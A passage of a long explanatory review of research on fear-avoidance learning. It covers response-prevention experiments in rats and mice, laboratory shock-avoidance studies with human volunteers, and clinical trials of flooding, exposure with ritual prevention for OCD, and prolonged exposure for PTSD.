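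The rats with longer training did not receive significantly more shocks, because well-trained rats avoid nearly all of them. But they had spent 77 minutes on the platform during the tones, compared with 28 minutes for the other rats, which may be why losing it seemed to make them anxious. After the test, they also spent less time in the open arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety in rats. However, the rats with longer training also began blocking later, 21 days after their first shock instead of 9, and Martínez-Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that this delay could have made their fear harder to extinguish.

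Earlier experiments had similar results. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Mineka in which rats learned to jump up to avoid a shock. Increasing the rats' training from two days to six delayed extinction.

Rats trained for longer could still learn from blocking, but they needed more of it. In a new group of rats with 20 days of avoidance training, 10 days of blocking reduced the share of persistent rats, those that still went back to the platform, to 37%. This was about the same share as after 8 days of training and 4 days of blocking. The longer blocking also reduced freezing.

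### A barrier that no longer blocked anything

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues gave the persistent rats further tests. Some rats heard another tone an hour later, still without the barrier. Others heard it with the barrier in a different corner, where it did not block the platform. The next day, the researchers removed the barrier and the platform and measured how long the rats spent in the corner where the platform had been. The table shows average time on the platform, or in its old corner, as a percentage of the tone's duration.

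| Later test | 8 days of training: first test → later test | 20 days of training: first test → later test |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 89 → 28 | 87 → 70 |
| Barrier in another corner | 85 → 17 | 89 → 29 |
| No barrier and no platform | 86 → 39 | 88 → 85 |

The barrier made a large difference for the rats with 20 days of training. They mostly stayed off the platform when the barrier was in sight, although they could have stepped onto it as easily as before. The barrier had appeared only when the shocks stopped, so it had apparently become a sign that the tone was safe. These rats had learned something during blocking, but did not apply it once the barrier was gone.

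The drop from 89% to 28% in the less-trained rats is harder to interpret. The researchers had picked these rats because they scored high on a single tone, and animals chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. Two of the groups also had only five rats each.

Removing the barrier also increased fear in the rats with 8 days of training, which froze more at the first test than they had at the end of blocking. Psychologists call this renewal, the return of extinguished fear when the surroundings change. Renewal is a particular problem for response prevention because making the response possible again necessarily changes the situation.

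Ball and Gunaydin suggest that rats may keep avoiding after blocking out of habit, which would explain why they avoid when they show little fear. They say the longer training produced habitual avoidance and more activity in frontostriatal regions, which link the frontal cortex and the striatum. But the increase occurred in persistent rats trained for 8 days, and was significant only in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Persistent rats trained for 20 days had no such increase in any of the 20 regions the researchers examined, although with only four or five persistent rats in each group, they could easily have missed an increase.

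The effect of the barrier also counts against a pure habit, because a rat that steps up automatically when the tone sounds should do so whether or not a barrier stands in another corner. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues think it more likely that these rats were still trying to avoid a shock. But a habit can also depend on its surroundings, so to settle the question, researchers would have to make stepping up clearly worthless and see whether the rats still did it.

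### Rats with no control over the shocks

If long practice at avoiding makes fear harder to extinguish, any history of avoidance might do so to some degree. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that could avoid shocks with "yoked" rats that could not. Each yoked rat was paired with an avoiding rat and got a shock only when its partner did. Both rats therefore experienced the same tones and shocks, but only the avoiding rat had any control.

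In the first of three experiments, the researchers removed the platform and played tones without shock for four days, so the rats that had learned to avoid could no longer do so. Freezing fell at about the same rate in these rats and the yoked rats. The former avoiders suppressed their lever pressing more than the yoked rats on the first day and less on the second, and by the third day the groups were equal. In the other two experiments, avoiders kept their platform during extinction, and the groups again did not differ consistently. In the third experiment, freezing and suppression had increased by about the same amount in both groups a week after the last extinction session.

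In the first experiment, the researchers predicted that having had control would help rats learn that the tone was safe. In the second, they predicted that keeping the platform would slow this learning. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers suggest that the platform did not slow learning because the rats had to give up food to use it.

These rats had only two days of avoidance training. None avoided persistently in the second experiment, and only 2 of 11 continued to avoid in the third. A short history of avoidance doesn't seem to make fear harder to extinguish, but a long one still could. Extending the yoked design to 20 days would be difficult because once the avoiders became skilled, they and their yoked partners would get almost no shocks. The partners' fear would then start to extinguish before the researchers meant it to.

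All the rats in these platform experiments were male. In *Female rats adopt a safety-first strategy*, Reimer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten females and nine males on a version of the task with a sharp conflict between food and safety, and found that the females put safety first. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites a platform study in which females' avoidance was harder to extinguish. Persistent avoidance may therefore be more common among females.

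### The value of reaching safety

Blocking could also reduce avoidance by making safety less rewarding. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (Macdonald, Ma and colleagues, 2026), mice learned to cross a hurdle during a warning signal to end the signal and prevent a shock. As the mice learned, nerve fibres running from the paraventricular thalamus, deep in the brain, to the nucleus accumbens became more active at the moment of successful avoidance. When the researchers silenced these fibres at that moment, the mice avoided less reliably. Using a computer model of the mice's learning, the researchers attributed this to a lower value of safety, not to slower learning of what to do.

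Trained mice then had one session in which a transparent barrier blocked the hurdle and the warning signal came without shock. When the researchers removed the barrier and left the shock off, the mice avoided about half as often as before, and the signal in the nerve fibres fell. After the researchers turned the shock back on, both avoidance and the nerve fibre signal recovered, often to a higher level than before blocking.

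This suggests that blocking can change what the animal gains from avoiding. A mouse that no longer expects a shock on one side of the hurdle has less reason to value the other side. But the mice could also learn during the sessions after blocking, and the experiment had no comparison group that received only ordinary extinction, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the barrier.

### Response, fear or expectation of harm

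Blocking might remove the avoidance response, the fear of the warning signal or the expectation of harm. Of these, it seems to reduce fear most dependably, if it lasts long enough. The rats that heard 45 to 75 tones without a platform froze very little afterwards, and ten days of blocking reduced fear even in rats with 20 days of avoidance training. The main evidence against this is that Page's rats were still afraid after blocking, but Page blocked only briefly and measured fear by how willing the rats were to walk back in.

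The avoidance response can persist after blocking. Most rats use the platform less once the barrier is removed, but in these experiments a quarter or more went back to it, including some that hardly froze. Actor-critic models, which learn the value of situations separately from the choice of actions, offer one explanation.

The expectation of harm is harder to assess because rats can't report what they expect. Blocking should correct the expectation that a shock will follow if the rat doesn't respond, and the rats' falling fear suggests that it does so while the barrier is in place. But the rats with 20 days of training seem to have learned that no shock comes when the barrier is there, which gave them little reason to stay on the grid once the barrier was removed. If they had concluded that the shock was gone for good, it should not have mattered whether there was a barrier in the corner.

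## Laboratory experiments with human volunteers

Human volunteers, unlike rats, can say how likely they think a shock is, so experiments with them can track the expectation of harm while avoidance is blocked, as well as bodily arousal and avoidance. Most volunteers are students, and the harm is usually a brief electric shock, set for each person at a level that is unpleasant but not painful.

### A lamp, a shock and a button

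Vervliet and Indekeu showed 20 volunteers, mostly first-year psychology students, a picture of an office with a desk lamp. On each trial the lamp turned blue or yellow for nine seconds. The experimenters had told the volunteers that blue meant a shock to the forearm and yellow meant no shock. In some phases a red button appeared on the screen for two seconds, and clicking it cancelled the shock. The volunteers rated each trial as safe, uncertain or dangerous, and electrodes on the palm measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat.

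| Phase | Trials with each colour | Red button | Shock after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | 2 | Absent | Always |
| Avoidance training | 8 | Present | Unless the person clicks |
| Blocking | 8 or 12 | Absent | Never |
| Avoidance test | 4 | Present | Never |
| Final test | 4 | Absent | Never |

The phases followed one another without a break, so the volunteers had to work out for themselves that the shocks had stopped.

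Clicking the button cancels the shock but leaves the lamp on. Most human experiments work this way, whereas rodents usually run to a safe place, which also ends the warning signal, as Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024) point out in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*. The animal experiments left open whether blocking works only because a blocked animal spends longer with the thing it fears. The human experiments help with this question because a person who clicks sees the blue lamp for just as long as a person who doesn't.

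### Expecting a shock after many safe trials

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, trained volunteers to press a button to avoid a shock, then presented the warning signal without shock. One group could still press the button during this phase, and a control group could not. At a final test without the button, the control group's expectation of shock and skin conductance response to the signal had fallen as normal, but both remained high in the group that had been free to press.

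If pressing left the signal on, as it usually does, both groups were exposed to it equally, and the control group learned more only because its members could not avoid. In that case, blocking would do more than add time with the signal. The result also fits Seligman and Johnston's account, since people who press every time never see what happens when they don't. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* reports two further experiments in which a precaution that ruled out the harm kept people from learning that the signal was now safe.

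### What came back with the button

In Vervliet and Indekeu's experiment, danger ratings for the blue lamp fell during avoidance training as people learned that clicking the button worked. When the button disappeared, the ratings rose to about their level before anyone could avoid, and skin conductance rose too. Both then declined during blocking, but not completely, and people who had 12 blocked trials with each colour did no better than people who had 8.

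When the button returned, people clicked it again, mostly at the blue lamp. They clicked less than they had during training, but the drop was not reliably larger for blue than for yellow. The experiment had no comparison group without blocking, so it can't show how much of this modest drop came from blocking.

People's ratings of the blue lamp's danger did not rise when the button returned, but they rose above their level at the end of blocking when it was taken away again. Vervliet and Indekeu suggest that what people learn without a button may stay tied to its absence, much as the rats with long training stayed off the platform only while the barrier was in sight. They also suggest that a button people have used against shocks may itself remind them of shocks. People may also have taken the button's return as a sign that the shocks were back. Anyone who then clicked every time would have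 found nothing to contradict this, and would have had reason to worry when the button went away again.

Wake, van Reekum and Dodd (2021), in *The Effect of Social Anxiety on the Acquisition and Extinction*, used the same design with more participants and blocked avoidance for longer. A photograph of a woman's face signalled a shock together with a voice shouting "Get lost". The avoidance analysis covered 78 young women, who saw this face 16 times while avoidance was blocked and then 8 times with the space bar available again. The table gives the estimates for women one standard deviation below and above the group's average social anxiety score.

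| Social anxiety | Avoidance of the dangerous face in training | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 82% | 36% |
| High | 79% | 63% |

Avoidance more than halved among the less anxious women but fell by only about a fifth among the more anxious ones. The more anxious women also expected harm from the dangerous face more strongly after blocking, which may be why they went on avoiding it.

In both experiments, people were still somewhat afraid when they were able to avoid again, so the results don't show whether human avoidance can outlast fear, as it seemed to in the rats that hardly froze but still went back to the platform. Vervliet and Indekeu think that when avoiding is easy, even a little remaining fear may be enough to bring avoidance back.

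### Avoidance that worked always, half the time or never

Clicking always worked in Vervliet and Indekeu's task, but everyday precautions are often less reliable. Zuj, Xia and colleagues give the example of social anxiety in *Negative Reinforcement Rate and Persistent Avoidance Following Response-Prevention Extinction*. Switching off a phone stops every invitation, but avoiding eye contact at a party doesn't always stop people from starting a conversation.

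In one experiment, 99 volunteers from a university were divided into three equal groups. During training, pressing the space bar cancelled every shock for the first group, half the shocks for the second and none for the third. All three groups then saw the warning signal 20 times without shock while free to press the bar, 8 times with pressing blocked, and 4 times while free to press again.

The earlier calculation of how a rat might update its beliefs also applies to this design. Suppose that a connected shock would follow every signal unless a press cancelled it, and that a press works with probability *e*. Each time a person presses and feels nothing, the odds that the shock is still connected are multiplied by *e*. If presses always work, the odds never change. If they work half the time, someone who starts out 90% sure that the shock is connected will be about 53% sure after three uneventful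 presses and 12% sure after six. If presses never work, a single uneventful press is enough to show that the shock is disconnected.

During the 20 free trials, ratings of the chance of shock fell fastest in the group whose presses had never worked and slowest in the group whose presses had always worked. But people gave these ratings after their chance to press, so those whose presses had always worked already expected few shocks, and their ratings had less room to fall.

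The calculation explains the next result less well. When the researchers removed the option to press, the expectation of shock rose in all three groups. This makes sense for people who had relied on a perfect safeguard, but the third group had just seen 20 signals pass without shock and had no working safeguard that could explain why. Perhaps they thought the change on the screen meant that the rules had changed.

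Across the groups, people pressed on average at 72% of the warning signals in training, 58% during the free trials and about 46% after blocking. The last drop is hard to attribute to blocking, because pressing had already fallen before blocking began and every group went through it. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they pressed after blocking, although Zuj and colleagues write in the abstract that avoidance was more persistent when it had worked more often. They suggest that patients might benefit from seeing their precautions fail now and then before exposure treatment starts. The participants' ratings of expectation support this idea to some extent, but the data on pressing support it very little.

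### Removing the button or asking people not to press it

Therapists can rarely make avoidance physically impossible, so they usually ask patients to refrain from it, for example by having someone with agoraphobia sit far from the exit of a theatre. Vervliet and Indekeu therefore ran a second experiment with 20 new volunteers. This time they left the red button on the screen during blocking and displayed a message asking people not to click it, and nobody did. In a later message, they told the volunteers that they were free to click again.

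The results were similar. Fear jumped when people could no longer click, then gradually declined, and clicking resumed afterwards. But clicking fell further from its level in training than it had in the first experiment. People who leave a visible button alone practise what the test requires, unlike people who have no button.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between two separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. The instruction not to click may also have had its own effect, since people may keep holding back afterward out of politeness or because they conclude that the experimenters consider clicking unnecessary.

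Pittig and Wong (2021), in *Incentive-based, instructed, and social observational extinction of avoidance*, tested other ways of getting people to stop avoiding while avoidance was still possible. After the usual training, 160 volunteers had 12 trials without shock on which they chose between a button that prevented shocks and one that didn't. One group had no special treatment. A second group earned ten cents each time they chose not to avoid. The experimenters asked a third group to press the non-avoidance button to test whether a shock would come, and showed a fourth group a video of someone else choosing not to avoid.

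On the first two trials, volunteers who received no special treatment avoided 70% of the time, those who were paid or watched the video about 40%, and those who were given the instruction 13%. Avoidance in the paid group soon fell to the instructed group's level. Both groups were still afraid at first, putting the chance of a shock at 55% to 62% and showing higher skin conductance than the untreated group. They avoided less despite this fear, which then declined. When the researchers later took both buttons away, fear rose in the untreated and video groups but not in the paid and instructed groups.

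That experiment did not include blocking. In a two-day follow-up, Pittig and Wong (2022), in *Reducing the return of avoidance and fear by directly targeting avoidance*, compared blocking with payment and instruction. On the first day, all three reduced fear by similar amounts. On the second day, when everyone was free to avoid, people who had been through blocking avoided more than the others. They also avoided more after a procedure designed to bring the old fear back.

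These experiments provide fairly consistent evidence that practising not avoiding, while avoidance is possible, helps people stop avoiding. Blocking avoidance gives people evidence that no harm follows but does not give them this practice. The two-day experiment provides the strongest support because it compared the methods within one design and tested people after a delay.

### When avoiding is cheap

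People may keep pressing a useless button simply because pressing costs them nothing. If *p* is the chance of a shock that a person still believes in, *H* is how bad the shock would be and *c* is the cost of pressing, it makes sense to press whenever

*p* × *H* > *c*.

If *c* is zero, any remaining doubt is a reason to click, even for someone who is 95% sure that the shocks are over. The clicks that came back after blocking therefore don't necessarily mean that people had failed to learn. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* makes a similar point, that people who lose nothing by avoiding have little reason to find out whether the threat is still real.

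Some clinical avoidance is about as easy as pressing the button in these experiments. Carrying anti-anxiety pills takes almost no effort, and other people may not notice that someone is avoiding eye contact. Other avoidance, such as refusing to leave the house, means giving up a great deal, and we can learn little about it from experiments in which people lose nothing by pressing a button.

Pittig and Wong found that avoidance fell sharply when it cost participants even a small amount of money. Only three randomly chosen trials counted towards the payment, so nobody could earn more than 30 cents in total. Participants may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, but they also probably did not mind the shocks very much. If so, it would be risky to assume that a modest reward would reduce avoidance in a patient who fears a heart attack.

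Another drawback of avoidance is that it can fail. In *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* (Labrenz, Kalenbach and colleagues, 2025), 33 healthy volunteers learned that a visual signal predicted visceral pain, which comes from internal organs. They could then accept the pain or try to avoid it. Trying to avoid it sometimes worked, but at other times the pain came at an unpredictable moment, as can happen to people with irritable bowel syndrome who give up one food after another.

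The volunteers chose to avoid on 55% of trials. They tried again after 80% of successes and 66% of failures. Those who avoided more were more afraid of the signal at the end of this phase, after accounting for how afraid they had been beforehand. Fear of the signal remained elevated through a further phase without pain.

This seems to conflict with *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, in which the rats' fear faded normally even though avoiding had meant losing food. Losing food may work differently from occasionally failing to avoid, because it gives an animal a reason to stop avoiding, whereas an occasional failure makes the harm less predictable but leaves avoidance worth trying. Labrenz and colleagues also had no group that could not avoid, so the pain itself may have sustained the fear.

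### Signals that say the danger has passed

Avoidance may bring a benefit that remains after the shocks stop. In everyday life, a precaution often produces some sign that it has worked, such as the click of a lock. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) examined whether such signs can keep people avoiding after the threat is gone.

In their first experiment, 72 people learned that striped patterns tilted at some angles led to an unpleasant picture. If they pressed the space bar in time, a coloured square appeared instead. The researchers then stopped showing the unpleasant picture, without telling anyone, and introduced two new patterns at angles halfway between the dangerous and the safe ones. Pressing produced the square during one of these patterns and nothing during the other, and people pressed more during the one that produced the square.

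The effect appeared in four of five experiments, including a laboratory experiment that used a loud noise instead of the picture. It did not appear when the researchers compared the square with a differently coloured one, perhaps because people treated the two squares as equivalent.

Such a safety signal could explain why avoidance returns after blocking. While the button is gone, a person learns that no shock comes, but cannot learn that the signal after a press has lost its value. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include blocking. The square may instead have worked as information rather than as a reward. During training it had meant that a press was successful, so people who saw it may have concluded that there was still something to prevent.

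Dymond describes a related 2018 experiment in which Angelakis and Austin presented safety signals regardless of what people did. This eliminated avoidance in volunteers with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. If the result is reliable, it suggests adding such signals to blocking, so that people no longer have to avoid to get them.

### Mild shocks, students and single sessions

These experiments are good for establishing cause and effect over an hour, because researchers can randomly assign people to conditions and control exactly what they see. Several laboratories have found that people expect more harm when avoidance becomes impossible, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one task.

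Laboratory experiments are much less informative about avoidance that has lasted for years. Franke and colleagues describe 30 presentations of a warning signal as extensive training, while someone with a washing ritual may have performed it thousands of times. Most of the experiments also tested avoidance within minutes of blocking, while the learning was still fresh. Tests after a delay have given conflicting results. Pittig and Wong found that, on the second day, people avoided more after blocking than after the alternatives, but Dymond describes a 2017 experiment by Vervliet and colleagues in which avoidance fell after blocking and did not recover at a later test.

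The choice of volunteers probably makes blocking look more effective than it would be in patients. Vervliet and Indekeu excluded anyone with a psychiatric condition, and in Wake and colleagues' experiment, blocking worked least well for the most socially anxious women. But those women were students too, and Dymond found little research directly comparing how patients and healthy people learn and unlearn avoidance.

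Other features of the laboratory could make avoidance return more easily than it would elsewhere. Volunteers know that an experimenter controls the shocks and can switch them back on. When a button reappears, they can reasonably suspect that this has happened, and they lose nothing by clicking. A person who has stopped checking the front door gets no similar hint that the risk of burglary has returned.

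Zuj and colleagues also did not count presses of the space bar while it was disabled, so a participant who kept pressing it throughout would look the same in their data as one who had given up.

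## Clinical trials of flooding and exposure with response prevention

In the 1960s, when clinicians had little to offer people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), they began to borrow from the animal experiments. People with OCD perform rituals in response to recurrent frightening thoughts, such as the thought that a doorknob has infected them. *The Efficacy of Exposure Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders and Its Underlying Mechanisms* (Foa and McLean, 2015) reports that OCD was considered untreatable until the mid-1960s. Psychodynamic therapy, many drugs and several attempts to punish the rituals had failed. In one example from *Behavior Therapy for OCD*, the psychologist Arnold Lazarus gave a patient small electric shocks whenever she washed her hands compulsively, much as Solomon and his co-workers had shocked dogs for jumping.

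### Imagined scenes and a ward without water

In Stampfl's implosive therapy, the patient confronts what they fear entirely in imagination. Stampfl and Donald Levis described the therapy in a series of papers, including "Essentials of Implosive Therapy" (1967). The therapist presents the feared scenes as a story, which the patient may have to picture for more than an hour. Because the patient can avoid a scene by thinking about something else, the therapist has to keep the story going through the parts the patient would rather skip.

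*Implosive Therapy*, a guide to the method, explains that therapists sometimes save the most gruesome scenes for later and drop early parts of the story once they no longer cause anxiety. Patients may take home a tape of the story and listen to it once or twice a day. Some are more afraid after the first session than before it, so the guide recommends holding the second session soon, preferably the next day. Stampfl suggested ten to fifteen sessions in all.

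Victor Meyer, a psychologist at the Middlesex Hospital in London, used real objects and physically prevented the rituals. In 1966 he described his treatment of two women in hospital. One was so afraid of dirt and disease that she spent most of the day cleaning, and her doctors were considering brain surgery. Meyer, and later a nurse, brought her into contact with the things she feared and kept her from cleaning. They turned off the water in her room and gave her very little access to cleaning products. She was less anxious after four weeks and even less anxious after eight, by which time her cleaning had fallen to a tolerable level.

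The other woman had blasphemous thoughts about sex and took up to six hours to get dressed. Eleven years of psychoanalysis and a brain operation had not helped. Meyer exposed her to whatever set off the thoughts, partly in imagination, and stopped her from doing anything to relieve her anxiety. Her symptoms became manageable after nine weeks. Both women went back to normal lives, although neither was completely cured.

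Meyer called his paper "Modification of expectations in cases with obsessional rituals". He thought that his patients would stop their rituals once they no longer expected a disaster without them. Seligman and Johnston proposed a similar idea for animals seven years later.

Meyer and his colleagues later treated more patients. According to Foa and McLean, the treatment was highly successful in 10 of 15 cases and partly successful in the rest, and only two patients had relapsed five years later. Meyer had no comparison group, and being in hospital may itself have helped by taking patients away from the places where they usually carried out their rituals. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain marked improvement in 10 of 15 people with a supposedly untreatable disorder.

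### Flooding for phobias

The usual behavioural treatment for phobias at the time was systematic desensitization. A relaxed patient imagines a mildly frightening scene and moves on to a worse one only when the first no longer causes fear. Flooding starts with the worst scene and leaves out the relaxation.

Early experiments on volunteers with phobias did not settle whether flooding or desensitization was better. Barrett found in 1969 that flooding in imagination reduced fear of snakes faster than desensitization did, and Strahley had found an advantage for real exposure with escape blocked. But Mealiea got better results with desensitization for fear of snakes, as did Willis and Edwards for fear of mice. Two further experiments, on fear of snakes and on stage fright, found no significant difference.

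In 1971 the psychiatrist Isaac Marks and two colleagues in London compared flooding with desensitization in patients with long-standing phobias. Each patient had a course of both treatments, some starting with flooding and others with desensitization. In the flooding sessions, patients imagined themselves in the situations they feared most, and later they also practised in the real situations. They improved more with flooding.

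*Desensitization and Flooding (Implosion) in Treatment of Phobias* reports a similar trial with 40 patients who had agoraphobia or social phobias. During treatment they received an infusion of either salt water or thiopental, a sedative. With desensitization, patients improved gradually on either infusion. With flooding, they improved quickly and markedly on thiopental but only slightly on salt water.

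This is surprising, because diazepam made blocking less effective in rats, and Foa and McLean cite other experiments in which sedatives during extinction left animals more afraid afterwards. Perhaps thiopental helped patients to keep imagining a scene they would otherwise have avoided, whereas a rat behind a closed door cannot leave. The benefit may also have been short-lived.

Another trial, by Michael Gelder and colleagues, shows why treatments with several parts are hard to compare. Three groups received different treatments in imagination and then practised facing the real situations. *Problems in Exposure (Flooding) Research* (1974), a letter to the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, points out that this practice seemed to be much the same in every group. If facing the real situation produces most of the improvement, the groups would have had similar results even if the imagined treatments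 differed greatly in their effects.

### What exposure and ritual prevention each change

Meyer's treatment also had two parts, bringing patients into contact with what they feared and stopping their rituals. In most of the animal experiments the two can't be separated, because a closed door both keeps the rat in the feared compartment and prevents it from running. But a therapist can do one without the other, either by having a patient touch a dirty floor and letting her wash afterwards, or by asking her to stop washing without arranging any contact with dirt.

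In 1984, the American psychologist Edna Foa and her colleagues randomly assigned patients who feared contamination to exposure alone, ritual prevention alone, or both. Every group had 15 daily two-hour sessions, followed by a home visit.

Patients who had exposure, ritual prevention or both all improved significantly and were still better at follow-up. Those who had both improved more than either of the other groups on almost every measure, both after treatment and at follow-up. Compared with patients who had only ritual prevention, those who had only exposure were less anxious when they faced the feared situations but had stronger urges to carry out their rituals.

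This resembles the finding that fear and avoidance can change separately in rats. Exposure reduced fear more than ritual prevention did, but ritual prevention was better at reducing the urge to avoid, so leaving out either one leaves part of the problem untreated. The separation was only partial, because each treatment alone produced some overall improvement. That is unsurprising, since each treatment includes some of the other. A person who stops washing still touches doorknobs, and a person who spends two hours in contact with dirt does not wash it off during that time.

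The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a precaution prevents all learning. Patients who could wash after exposure became less afraid, even though they could have credited the washing when they didn't fall ill, just as volunteers who press a button can credit the button. They may have learned something else during the exposure, for example that contact with dirt is bearable, or they may have become less sure that dirt is dangerous because nothing happened before they washed.

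In 1980, Foa also tested whether imagined exposure helped patients whose main ritual was checking. One group spent two hours per session facing real situations. The other spent 90 minutes imagining the disasters they feared and 30 minutes facing real situations. Both groups refrained from rituals and improved equally, but more patients relapsed in the group without imagined exposure. Facing real situations may do little to reduce these patients' worst fears. For example, someone who checks the stove may be afraid of burning the house down, and a therapist can present that disaster only in imagination.

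### A trial against clomipramine and placebo

*Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination* (Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2005) is the main test of ERP against medication. Clomipramine is an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain, and it was then the best-studied medication for OCD. The researchers recruited adults at clinics in Philadelphia, New York and Winnipeg and assigned them to ERP, clomipramine, both, or a placebo pill.

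ERP began with two sessions for gathering information. Patients then had a two-hour session every weekday for three weeks, with up to two hours of homework a day. Each session included both real and imagined exposure. Patients started with situations that caused moderate distress and reached the one they feared most by the sixth exposure session. The therapists asked patients to stop their rituals entirely for the three weeks and discussed how the exposures related to what patients believed would happen.

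In the fourth week, therapists visited patients at home twice so that the patients could practise there. What patients learn in a clinic may not carry over to their homes, just as the rats described earlier stayed off their platform only while a barrier was in sight. Eight weekly 45-minute sessions followed, with no new exposures.

Assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received scored symptoms on the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale (Y-BOCS), which runs from 0 to 40. Patients needed a score of at least 16 to enter the trial. The assessors also rated how much each patient had improved, and patients rated "much improved" or "very much improved" counted as responders.

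| | ERP | Clomipramine | Both | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 37 | 47 | 33 | 32 |
| Began treatment | 29 | 36 | 31 | 26 |
| Finished 12 weeks | 21 | 27 | 19 | 20 |
| Response among those who began | 62% | 42% | 70% | 8% |
| Response among those who finished | 86% | 48% | 79% | 10% |
| Average Y-BOCS at the start | 24.6 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Average Y-BOCS of those who finished | 11.0 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 22.2 |

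After 12 weeks, the average patient on clomipramine was still ill enough to have entered the trial, and the average patient who had received ERP was not. Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, so that they can compare trials that use different scales:

effect size = (average score in the comparison group − average score in the treated group) / standard deviation.

Among those who finished, the standard deviation for ERP and placebo together was about 7.2 points. The effect size of ERP compared with placebo is therefore (22.2 − 11.0) / 7.2, or about 1.6, which is very large for a psychological treatment. Compared with clomipramine, ERP's effect size is about 0.9.

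These figures somewhat overstate how well the treatments work, because they leave out everyone who withdrew. Of the 37 people assigned to ERP, eight withdrew as soon as they learned their assignment. If everyone who withdrew is counted as a failure, ERP helped 18 of 37 people (49%) and clomipramine helped 15 of 47 (32%). By this measure, ERP still does better, but it helps only about half of the people a doctor might offer it to.

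In the comparison with clomipramine, ERP patients also spent more time with a clinician. They had about 40 hours with a therapist after the first two sessions, while patients on medication saw a psychiatrist for half an hour a week, or about 6 hours in total. The extra attention and encouragement could account for part of the difference in outcomes.

Other trials suggest that they don't account for all of it. In *Controlled trial of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (1997), 18 patients received about 15 hours of either ERP or general training in managing anxiety, all within three weeks. ERP did better. Foa and McLean also describe a trial by Blair Simpson and colleagues with patients who still had symptoms despite medication. Adding ERP helped them more than adding stress management on the same schedule. In a later trial by the same group, ERP also did better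 than risperidone, an antipsychotic that doctors often add to such medication, and risperidone did no better than a placebo.

Adding clomipramine to ERP made no significant difference in the 2005 trial, but the trial did not test the combination well. Patients on both treatments took lower doses of clomipramine than patients on the drug alone, and the intensive part of ERP ended before the drug had been given the four to six weeks it needs to work. Foa and colleagues add that ERP alone worked so well that it left little room for improvement.

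### Effects, remission and relapse across trials

Wang, Miguel and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of psychological treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorders*, found 48 randomized trials, published between 1992 and the start of 2023, that compared a psychological treatment for OCD with a control group. Yet Reid (2021), who reviewed trials of cognitive behavioural therapy that included ERP, describes the size of its effect as uncertain, even though it is the psychological treatment of choice.

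The effect is hard to judge because it depends heavily on the comparison, as it did when Dickson's confined rats did better than some groups and no better than others. *Mindfulness- and acceptance-based programmes for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reviews 46 trials of programmes that teach patients to notice unwanted thoughts without acting on them. Their effect size was 1.66 against a waiting list and 0.02, practically no difference, against cognitive behavioural therapy and ERP. Patients can evidently do as well in programmes that aren't called ERP. But the treatments may overlap more than their different names imply, because someone who learns to have a thought without acting on it is also refraining from a ritual.

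Trials also differ in what they count as success. In *Family-based cognitive behavioral therapy versus family-based psychoeducation and relaxation training*, a trial with children and adolescents, a response meant that symptoms had fallen by at least 30%. In the therapy group 47% responded, compared with 26% of those given education and relaxation training. Only 22% and 12% improved enough to no longer meet the criteria for OCD, and that difference was not significant. Parents who hear that nearly half of the children responded to therapy might reasonably expect more improvement than these results show.

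ERP seems to work outside research clinics too. Foa and McLean cite a study of 110 ordinary outpatients, whom the clinic had not screened for other disorders or earlier treatment failures. Their symptoms fell by 60% on average. Daily sessions aren't essential, since twice-weekly ERP did about as well in another study. Foa and colleagues write that one-hour weekly sessions have generally done worse, which is unfortunate because most clinics can offer only weekly sessions.

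Some patients take much longer than 12 weeks to recover. *Remission Trajectories During Low-Intensity Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* grouped 47 patients, who saw a therapist about once a month, by their progress over two years. Eighteen recovered early, with an average Y-BOCS score of 3 after one year and 4 after two. Ten recovered later, averaging 12 after one year and 3 after two. The other 19 still averaged 16 after two years. Most of the patients were also taking medication and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from ERP. The results suggest, however, that a three-month trial will count as failures some people who would have recovered with more time.

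Much less is known about how well ERP protects against relapse. The early follow-ups were encouraging but small. *Relapse rates in stable obsessive-compulsive disorder after antidepressant discontinuation versus maintenance* combined nine trials with 1,084 people and found that those who stayed on antidepressants relapsed less often than those who switched to a placebo. Patients had received ERP in only one of these trials, so the review provides little evidence on whether people who have had ERP can safely stop taking antidepressants.

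### Prolonged exposure for post-traumatic stress disorder

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) avoid memories and reminders of something terrible that happened to them. A soldier who survived a roadside bomb may be unable to drive past litter, because in the war litter could hide explosives. In the 1980s Foa and her colleagues developed prolonged exposure to treat PTSD, at first in rape survivors.

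The treatment has two main parts. Patients gradually return to safe places and activities they have been avoiding, such as driving on a motorway. In the sessions, they also repeatedly relive the traumatic event in imagination and recount it aloud, then talk with the therapist about how the experience compared with what they had feared. Many patients believe that if they let themselves remember, they will go mad or never stop being afraid, and avoiding the memory prevents them from finding out that this is wrong.

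In a 2010 meta-analysis of 13 trials, Mark Powers and colleagues found that patients who received prolonged exposure did better than control groups by about one standard deviation. Foa, who worked on the meta-analysis, has also led many of the trials of ERP. In psychotherapy research, treatments tend to do better in trials run by people who believe in them. This may reflect bias, or enthusiasts may deliver the treatment better.

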